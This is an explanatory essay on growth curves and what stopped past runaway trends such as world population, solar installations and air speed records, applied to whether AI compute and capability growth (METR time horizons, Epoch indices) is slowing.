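# What ended past runaway trends, and whether the same mechanisms could slow AI

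## How a growing trend stops: growth curves and kinds of feedback

Many quantities have grown fast enough to alarm forecasters and then slowed, levelled off or fallen. World population growth, the clock speed of computer processors, the price of oil, epidemic case counts, investment in railways and telecoms, and the output of ozone-destroying chemicals all did so, for different reasons. Several measures of artificial intelligence (AI) are now growing very fast, and people who expect AI to slow often cite this history. How strongly this history supports that expectation depends on what stopped each trend and whether anything similar acts on AI.

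### Three growth curves

Three equations cover most of the curves that forecasters fit to such data. In each, N is the size of the growing thing and dN/dt is its growth per unit of time.

Exponential growth follows dN/dt = rN. The quantity N grows by a constant percentage per period, so its doubling time stays the same (about 0.69 divided by r). *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) traces the equation to Thomas Malthus, who took r to be the birth rate minus the death rate and assumed it was constant. Under this assumption, each person adds the same amount to growth however large the population is. The curve becomes very steep but stays finite at every date.

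Hyperbolic growth follows dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant. The percentage growth rate is N/C, so it rises with N. This is positive feedback, in which growth produces something that speeds up further growth. The solution is N = C/(t* − t), which reaches infinity at the finite date t*. If C is 1,000 and N is now 10, the next three doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into a century. Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/N against time, because hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line falling to zero. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960, and it reached infinity in 2026. No real quantity can become infinite, so the growth must change before t*.

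Logistic growth follows dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling, or carrying capacity. Pierre-François Verhulst added the bracket to Malthus's equation because he reasoned that growth must exhaust its resources. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero. This is negative feedback, meaning that growth produces something that reduces further growth. The result is an S-curve that starts out exponential, is steepest at N = K/2 (the inflection point), and then flattens. The equation makes two strong assumptions, that the ceiling never moves and that every added unit, beginning with the first, lowers the growth rate per unit by the same amount.

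When multiplied out, Verhulst's equation is Malthus's with a squared term subtracted. Yakovenko points out that adding the squared term instead gives a curve that begins exponentially and turns hyperbolic. So a quantity that is still small and growing by a steady percentage could later level off or grow explosively.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

Take two logistic curves with the same r, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. The bracket (1 − N/K) gives the growth rate at each size:

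| Size N | Growth rate if the ceiling is 100 | Growth rate if the ceiling is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% of r | 99.9% of r |
| 10 | 90% of r | 99% of r |
| 50 | 50% of r | 95% of r |
| 100 | zero | 90% of r |

With r at 0.4 a year, the curve with the low ceiling takes 6.0 years to climb from 1 to 10, and the curve with the high ceiling takes 5.8. Measurement errors of a few per cent would hide that difference. The gap is clear by N = 50, which the curves reach after 11.5 and 9.9 years, but by then the low-ceiling curve has reached its inflection point.

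Real processes can be harder to predict than this. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs curves that grow exponentially up to half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest begins to slow, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point could not distinguish them. Sales of new products may well behave this way. Enthusiasts make all the early purchases, and if everyone else buys for different reasons, early sales figures contain no information about demand from everyone else.

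Curve-fitting software will estimate a ceiling from early data, but the estimate is biased. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. The fitted inflection point kept landing close to the day of the forecast until the true one arrived. A survey of forecasting methods, *Forecasting* (2020), describes a similar bias: a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) is slightly more encouraging. It reports that data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve can in principle be used to estimate the ceiling, though with an extremely wide margin of error.

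The problem also affects real forecasts, such as those of "peak oil". In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues recount that forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak for decades while production rose. They had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a ceiling, because the Earth holds a finite amount of oil.

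### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters calling a plateau too early. In early 2016, ScienceAlert reported that the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected the world would add about 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year, with growth levelling out and then declining from 2017. The IEA later reported that the world added 634 GW in 2025. The researcher Auke Hoekstra charted the agency's successive outlooks against the real figures, and *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that the chart looks odd because each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected roughly flat annual installations.

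Greenpeace's solar projections were also too low, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, so dislike of solar does not explain the IEA's error. pv magazine described a check of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 that found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so general incompetence does not explain the error either.

The IEA had a reasonable defence. Its article *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* argued that deployment depends largely on government decisions and that falling costs do not guarantee growth. Onshore wind kept getting cheaper, yet annual additions dropped from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017. Extending the solar curve also gave inaccurate forecasts. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) included an illustrative projection that continued the previous thirty years' growth rate of 42.5% a year,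 which put solar at 20% of the world's energy use in 2027. In 2025 solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and electricity is only part of energy use.

Then, in 2026, solar additions fell. The IEA expects 547 GW, down 14% and the first fall in over a decade, according to Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) also reports a fall, but counts it as the first since 2018. In December 2025, the research firm BloombergNEF forecast only a slight dip, to 649 GW, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). By late November 2026, it had cut that forecast to 556 GW. Both the IEA and BloombergNEF expect growth to resume in 2027, but at a slower pace.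 If this is the plateau that the IEA projected in 2016, it came about a decade late and at more than ten times the projected level.

Air speed records, by contrast, levelled off. The official record rose from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,332 km/h in 1965. At that rate of growth, aircraft would have reached about 130,000 km/h by 2025, more than three times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Instead, a Lockheed SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h in July 1976, and no crewed jet has officially flown faster since.

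The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as the work of three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. This ended when nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop the next. A lack of customers seems to have mattered more than physical limits, because faster flight was possible. The X-15 rocket plane flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA craft with an air-breathing engine reached 10,870 km/h in 2004.

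The Astral Codex Ten essay mainly criticizes the habit of answering any forecast by saying that all exponentials eventually flatten. One of its examples is an S-curve that a team fitted to AI progress in early 2026, just before a new model exceeded it. If a forecaster knows nothing about a trend, the essay suggests assuming that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. It sensibly favors finding out what drives the trend and what could interrupt it.

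### Resource limits, behavioural responses and policy

Three things interrupt trends: resource limits, behavioural responses and policy. A resource limit is a physical input that nobody can increase fast enough to sustain the growth. A behavioural response is a change that people or firms make, without being ordered to, because of the trend's effects. Policy is a binding rule or organised programme that one or more governments adopt to change the trend.

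The three overlap a good deal. Scarcity usually acts through prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it or switch to something else, usually before the country runs out. The slowdown therefore consists of people's decisions, even though the limit is material. Policy often follows fear, and frightened people may change their behaviour before a law takes effect, so its date can be a poor guide to its effect. Governments also create scarcity, through quotas or export bans, and relieve it.

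The immediate cause of a break in a trend is the event after which growth changed. The underlying cause is the condition that allowed the event to have that effect, and that might have stopped the trend some other way without the event. A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether growth would resume, and for how long, if someone reversed the event.

The solar downturn in China combined a policy change with a behavioural response to price. China installed 315 GW in 2025, more than half the world total, but in April 2026 its installations were 79% lower than a year earlier, according to *Why China's solar boom is slowing down* (Patel, 2026). The immediate cause was policy. In 2025 China changed its power system so that solar and wind producers had to sell on the open market, at far lower prices than before, as Øvrebø explains. Developers responded to the lower prices by building less.

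The underlying cause is closer to a resource limit. BloombergNEF finds that several large markets are reaching saturation, so solar farms have to switch off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid, and their power sells for less. China is presumably among them. If its government restored the old prices, installations would probably rebound, but the grid would still have to absorb the midday surplus.

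### Why delay causes overshoot

Negative feedback produces a smooth plateau only if it acts promptly. In the logistic equation the growth rate responds to the size of N at that very moment. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson changed this in 1948 by letting growth respond to the size N had some time earlier:

dN/dt = rN(t) × (1 − N(t − T)/K), where T is the delay.

What happens next depends on r multiplied by T. If the product is below about 0.37, N rises to the ceiling and stays there. Between 0.37 and 1.57, N overshoots the ceiling, then settles after a series of shrinking swings. Above 1.57, the booms and crashes continue indefinitely. With r at 0.4 a year, these thresholds correspond to delays of about eleven months and just under four years. Tripling r cuts both delays to a third, so a response quick enough for a slow trend can be much too late for a fast one.

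A cruder calculation is often enough. If a trend doubles every year and meets no resistance until two years after it passes a sustainable level, it will by then have reached four times that level.

People take time to notice a problem, agree on what to do and then do it, and these delays add up. If the response involves construction, there is also lead time, the delay between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. Lead times can cause gluts as easily as shortages. Many firms order factories while prices are high, the factories open at about the same time, and prices collapse.

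Chinese solar manufacturing looks like a recent example. S&P Ratings (China)'s *China’s Photovoltaic Industry* (2026) describes severe oversupply, plummeting prices and losses across the whole industry. CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reports that more than 40 smaller firms have gone bankrupt, sold themselves or left the market. Lead time is unlikely to be the only cause, as S&P Ratings (China) also blames firms for making near-identical products and competing on price.

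### Signal, responder, delay and substitute

Four questions bring out how any particular trend broke.

- What signal warned of trouble? A price reaches everyone who buys the product, while a scientific measurement may reach only a few specialists.
- Who responded to it? People who bear the harm themselves tend to act unprompted. Where the harm falls on others, those who profit from the growth have less reason to stop, and a response is more likely to need policy.
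- After what delay? The useful comparison is with the trend's doubling time.
- What substitute was available? Substitution means reaching the same end by another input or method after the first has stalled.

In the Chinese solar case, the signal was overloaded grids and cheap midday power. The government responded first, with a reform, and developers followed. Installations fell steeply the next year. The closest thing to a substitute is building in other countries. The IEA expects China's share of new capacity to fall from over 60% to 53% over the next five years.

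A stalled method also stalls the larger trend unless another method replaces it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects eleven long data series on technological performance. They contain 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average, about as long as the average run of progress (20 years). The fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and had not started improving again when the series ended in 1970. The record height of structures did not increase for 46 years from 1963. Lasers raised the record brightness of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then stayed the same for 19 years.

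These figures are rough. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, and some were still under way when the data ended, so the true average is probably longer. The possible causes it lists include physical limits, regulation and changed incentives (cheap fuel, for instance, makes an efficient tractor less worthwhile). It also borrows innovation researcher Devendra Sahal's idea that engineers improve a basic design until they have the best version of it, and progress then stops until someone introduces a new basic design. The larger trend is then a series of S-curves, separated by plateaus that may be short or may last for decades.

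Aviation has had both. In April 1939 a piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h, a piston record that stood for thirty years. An engineer who judged at the time that piston engines were near their limit would have been nearly right, but quite wrong to conclude the same about aircraft, because by November 1945 a jet held the overall record at 976 km/h. The same judgement about jets in 1976 would have been right about both the engines and official air speed records. Faster engines existed by then, but nobody was paying to put them into a crewed successor.

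## What is growing in AI, and whether the growth has begun to slow

"AI scaling" can refer to the computing power that goes into AI models, the money that pays for it, or what the models can do. These grow at different rates, and one can slow while another speeds up. Computing power, chips and money are inputs. Results, such as scores on tests of ability, depend on both the amount of these inputs and how well developers use them.

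### Current growth rates

The rates below come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI, as updated on 5 November 2026.

| Measure | Kind | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Input | 5×, since 2020 | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Input | 2.5×, since 2024 (about 6× in 2023) | 9 months |
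| Chip performance per dollar | Input | 1.49×, since 2023 | 1.7 years |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Result | 14 points for reasoning models, 6 for others | None (a straight line) |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, into one number. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

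Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, and only a small part comes from cheaper chips. The amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.49× a year, so the same amount costs about a third less each year, but the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5× a year. The cost of reaching a fixed test score falls faster than the cost of computing because developers also find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations.

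Growth has clearly slowed for one input, the computing power of chips sold. It grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since. Part of the slowdown looks like the end of a one-off surge in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth of 2.5× a year is still exponential, and each year adds far more computing power than the year before.

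The first two rates in the table cannot both continue indefinitely. If training compute grows 5× a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 2.5×, the largest training run's share of all AI computing doubles each year. According to Epoch AI, the training trends appear set to continue through 2030. Four more years at these rates would multiply that share by 16, which is possible only if a frontier run now uses less than about 6% of the total. Otherwise, chip sales have to speed up or training compute has to grow more slowly. The 5× figure is also an average over six years, so growth could have slowed recently even if the average is correct.

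### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of results is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

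A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

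METR's first report, in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3× a year. Growth has since become much faster. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about 10× a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

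Even Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who follows these data closely and now works at METR, expected slower growth. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she already considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are uncertain. Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

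The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times. A plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend without changing its slope. One untested possibility is that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

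### The S-curve that put the inflection in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

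METR had rejected logistic curves because it saw no sign of slowing, and a fitted ceiling means little without one. METR works with the logarithm of the time horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon is about four minutes, as for GPT-5. The last few models therefore determine almost the whole curve, and their horizons happened to rise in roughly a straight line. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their errors and METR's are not fairly comparable.

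Later models provide a better test. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for the leading models on either side of June 2025: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. The fitted curve must have been near these values. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so this curve's ceiling was between three and four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling when the paper appeared. METR published its time horizon, about five hours, in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues' data stop one model earlier. Eleven days after the date on their paper, METR added Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of that model's very wide confidence interval is above four hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon, a working week, is about ten times the ceiling. METR has since changed its tasks, but that change could not plausibly have had nearly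 so large an effect.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, which divides ability into two parts:

time horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

Here c and g are constants. "Base" is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and it improves with more data and larger models. "Reasoning" is the quality of the reasoning that developers train on top of the base, and is zero for models that lack it. Each part follows its own S-curve. Because the parts multiply, better reasoning can keep total ability rising after the base has flattened. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026.

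They also prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows at a declining percentage rate between the first and the last, and then levels off. On this view, reasoning extended AI progress as the jet engine extended the rise in the air speed record, and growth will stop unless somebody finds another similarly powerful method.

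This model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, but its ceiling can be estimated roughly. By July, the reasoning part is halfway to its limit and the base part is probably close to its own, so the total can do little more than double after that. Cotra calculated that METR's long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, which corresponds to about 11 hours in July. The ceiling would then be a little over 20 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about twice that. So the two-part forecast has probably failed too, though the evidence is weaker because it rests on this reconstruction and on a single horizon from METR's new set of tasks.

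AI progress may still be a succession of S-curves, because even good data on the overall trend cannot show when the supply of new methods will run out. Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they accepted that exponential growth might continue. The later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still places the inflection point in the past.

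### Testing rival curves on later data

Ge and colleagues, like METR, judged their curves on the same data they had used to fit them, which favours curves with more adjustable parameters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) was stricter. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and measured how well they predicted the later part, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

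Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted four measures of AI progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the results show that progress sped up but don't give a precise new rate.

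Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not recently trained them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

None of the eight curves was an S-curve, so the study did not test Ge and colleagues' hypothesis directly. A pair of straight lines could have shown a slowdown, but it showed an acceleration. The two papers agree that reasoning models drove the recent gains but disagree on whether those gains were about to run out. METR's figures from the following months suggest they were not.

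### Work that is hard to check

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answer. Developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct results. It works best where checking is quick and easy, so progress may be slower elsewhere.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard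 it expects of an employee. These results show that ability on such work is lower, but finding out whether it is also growing more slowly would require the same tests on several generations of models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that growth is slower too. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

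Much of this gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that models do worse on messier work. Naam's claim about growth matters more. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. That is the best evidence so far of slower growth in results, but it covers four months at one company, and researchers may well have given the models harder tasks as the models improved.

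Evidence from Anthropic suggests instead that growth is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this estimate well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

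### Why the vertical axis matters

The ECI rises in a straight line while the time horizon rises exponentially, although both describe much the same models over the same years. The difference comes from their scales. If successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a test, relabeling those scores 2, 4, 8 and 16 makes the same progress exponential without changing the models' order or dates.

Growth by a constant percentage has a clear meaning only on a scale with equal units and a true zero. Training compute and chip sales have such scales, because an arithmetic operation is the same unit in 2020 and 2026. But the ECI's zero is set by convention, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130, and even the size of a point depends on statistical assumptions.

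Time horizons do have a true zero and equal units, but the units measure the length of tasks, and ability may not be proportional to that length. If it were, the rise from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6 would oddly imply that one update, in under three months, added more ability than the whole previous history of AI. It is at least as reasonable to assume that each doubling of the horizon represents a similar step in ability, in which case ability has grown in a straight line.

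Results on the WeirdML benchmark show linear or exponential growth depending on how they are measured. Epoch AI's index based on WeirdML rises along a single straight line. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results on the same benchmark into the time a human would need for the tasks, as estimated by a language model, and finds that this time doubles every 4.8 months, from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Opus 4.6.

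Doubling the time a task takes a human does not necessarily make it harder for AI by the same amount each time, either. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with task length in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

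Changes in measurement could also explain part of the acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks with multi-step problems appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If those benchmarks show larger differences between similar models than the older ones did, steady progress would look faster once the index included the new benchmarks.

The objection weakens claims about the shape of the curve, including some claims that growth is slowing. An inflection point depends on the axis, since a logistic curve in hours has one but its logarithm bends downwards from the start and has none. A ceiling does not depend on the axis. If models stopped improving at four-hour tasks, the line would go flat on any scale that ranks them correctly. Later models could therefore refute Ge and colleagues' ceiling, even though the date of the paper's inflection point means little.

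### A default for someone who does not know the mechanism

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay also estimates probabilities from its rule of thumb that a trend nobody understands will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The current trend in AI is seven years old, counted from 2019, and Alexander puts the chance that it ends within another two years at 22%.

The calculation assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life, so the seven years so far are equally likely to be any fraction of its total length. The trend lasts at least t more years if those seven years are at most 7/(7 + t) of the total, which has a probability of 7/(7 + t). The probability that it lasts at least two more years is therefore 7/9, or 78%, and the probability that it ends sooner is 22%.

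The probability falls to one half when t is 7, so the median is another seven years. Alexander's essay also calls this the average, but the formula makes very long trends likely enough that the average is infinite. A distribution with fewer very long trends (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 instead of 1) gives an average of seven more years. Under that distribution, the trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and the median is only about three more years.

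The starting date matters just as much. Alexander's rule is to count from the trend's last change, and Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. The faster trend is a little over two years old, so under the rule it has a 47% chance of ending within the next two years. If it ends, progress could return to its earlier, slower pace rather than plateau.

People also probably don't look at trends at random moments. They pay most attention when growth is most dramatic, which on an S-curve measured in its natural units is near the inflection point. This would make an early end more likely than the formula implies.

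Knowledge of the mechanism should override the default whenever it helps predict timing. An epidemiologist who knows how many people are still susceptible doesn't need to consider how long the epidemic has lasted. In AI, figures for chips and training compute already provide some information about timing. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects a Meta site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Construction on that scale makes a sudden halt in the growth of computing power unlikely before then, but computing power at the largest single site would grow only about 2.2× a year, well below the 5× trend in training compute. The default remains useful for what nobody can yet model, such as how often researchers will find another method as productive as reasoning.

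## World population, and AI that does AI research

World population grew at a rising percentage rate for centuries. The rate peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. The usual explanation for the acceleration is that more people had more ideas, and those ideas allowed more people to live. Some researchers now expect a similar loop in AI, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The reason the population loop stopped is therefore relevant to whether an AI loop would also stop.

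### Infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous forecast of runaway population growth is von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday* (1960). Most population models assume that crowding slows growth. The paper argued that the opposite could hold for creatures that communicate, because a larger population can organise better against hazards. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, describe the idea as a game between two players, humanity and nature. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the result is a hyperbola. With rounded constants, the fitted curve was:

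N ≈ 1.8 × 10¹¹ / (2026.9 − t)

Here t is the year, and the denominator reaches zero in November 2026. Yakovenko notes that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. That date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.5 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
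| 1990 | 4.9 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.7 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.5% | about 1% |

The formula underestimated world population until the mid-1990s, so anyone who compared only the totals would have thought population was running ahead of schedule. But the growth rate had fallen below the rate the formula predicted about twenty years earlier.

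Yakovenko refitted the hyperbola to data up to 2023. The new curve fits the data only from about 1700, and it reaches infinity in 2030. On a plot of 1/N, where N is the population and a hyperbola is a straight line, the points fall towards zero until about 2000 and then bend above the line. Yakovenko replaces the line with a curve that comes close to zero in 2030 and then rises again. On this curve, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and drops to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's 2024 projections put the peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion.

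Yakovenko's peak of 8.23 billion is almost certainly too low. The last data point in the fit is 8.06 billion, for 2023. Growth has recently averaged 0.85% a year, according to the blog post *Watching Population Bomb*, and at that rate the population would have passed the peak around the end of 2025. The shape of the peak comes from a technique physicists use to remove infinities, and it uses no data on births or deaths.

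The date of the break depends on the test used. When population grows hyperbolically, its growth rate divided by its size stays constant. This ratio was about 0.6 percentage points per billion people in the mid-1960s, had dropped to about 0.35 by 1988, and is now about 0.1. By this test the trend broke decades before 2000, which fits better with Zaccone and Trachenko's date of about 1970.

### The demographic transition

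Demographers call the process behind these numbers the demographic transition. At the start, women have many children and many of the children die. With 40 births and 39 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the population grows by only 0.1%. Then deaths fall while births stay high. At 35 births and 14 deaths, growth is 2.1%, close to the world figure in the 1960s. Eventually births fall too. The world now has roughly 16 births and just under 8 deaths per 1,000 people. In Japan, and in China since 2022, deaths exceed births and the population is shrinking.

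In northwestern Europe, death rates began a lasting decline in the late eighteenth century, but in most of the region birth rates did not follow until about the 1870s. Much of Asia, Africa and Latin America went through the same change later and faster. Death rates there fell steeply after 1945, helped by vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides already developed elsewhere. Birth rates started to fall in the 1960s across much of Asia and Latin America, and later in most of sub-Saharan Africa. The world population growth rate peaked in the 1960s because so many countries had low death rates and high birth rates at the same time.

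Birth rates could also fall very quickly once they started to decline. Britain took most of a century to go from six children per woman to three, but Iran took about ten years, starting in the mid-1980s. The world average has fallen from about five in the mid-1960s to about 2.3 now. The level that keeps a population constant in the long run is about 2.1.

Population keeps growing long after fertility falls. *Watching Population Bomb* calculates that fertility has come 93% of the way down to the replacement level of 2.1 births per woman, but the growth rate has come less than 60% of the way down to zero. High fertility in the past left the world with many young people, who are now having children. India's fertility is already about 2.0, yet its population is still growing. Even if every couple switched to replacement fertility tomorrow, the world's population would keep growing for a generation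 or more.

### Why people had fewer children

Better child survival could account for much of the fall from five or six births per woman to two or three. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five, compared with about one in 27 today. Parents who want two or three grown-up children need far fewer births once most children live. But child survival can't explain fertility of 1.6 in Europe or 0.8 in South Korea, where parents would not replace themselves even if every child survived. It also doesn't easily explain France, where births began to fall in the late eighteenth century, when child mortality was still very high.

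The evidence on schooling is better, because governments have sometimes expanded it suddenly. Nigeria introduced free primary education in 1976, and the economists Una Osili and Bridget Long (2008) compared women young enough to benefit with slightly older ones. Each extra year of school reduced the number of children a woman had by age 25 by about a quarter of a child, although she may have had some of those children later. Justin McCrary and Heather Royer (2011) found almost no effect in California and Texas, where the women they compared differed only slightly in schooling and nearly all had a good deal of it. Comparing the two results, I think it plausible that schooling matters most where girls would otherwise get very little.

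Paid work gives women a reason to delay having children. In an experiment that Robert Jensen published in 2012, recruiters visited randomly chosen villages in northern India for three years and helped young women get office jobs. Those women were less likely to marry or have a child during that period than women in the comparison villages. Three years is too short to show how many children they eventually had.

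Contraception helps people who want fewer children, but it may do less to make people want fewer. Births fell across Europe long before the pill existed. In the Matlab area of Bangladesh, health workers began taking contraceptives to homes in about half the villages in 1977, and fertility in those villages fell roughly 15% below that of the others. That is a substantial effect for one programme, but fertility across Bangladesh has fallen by about two-thirds since 1977.

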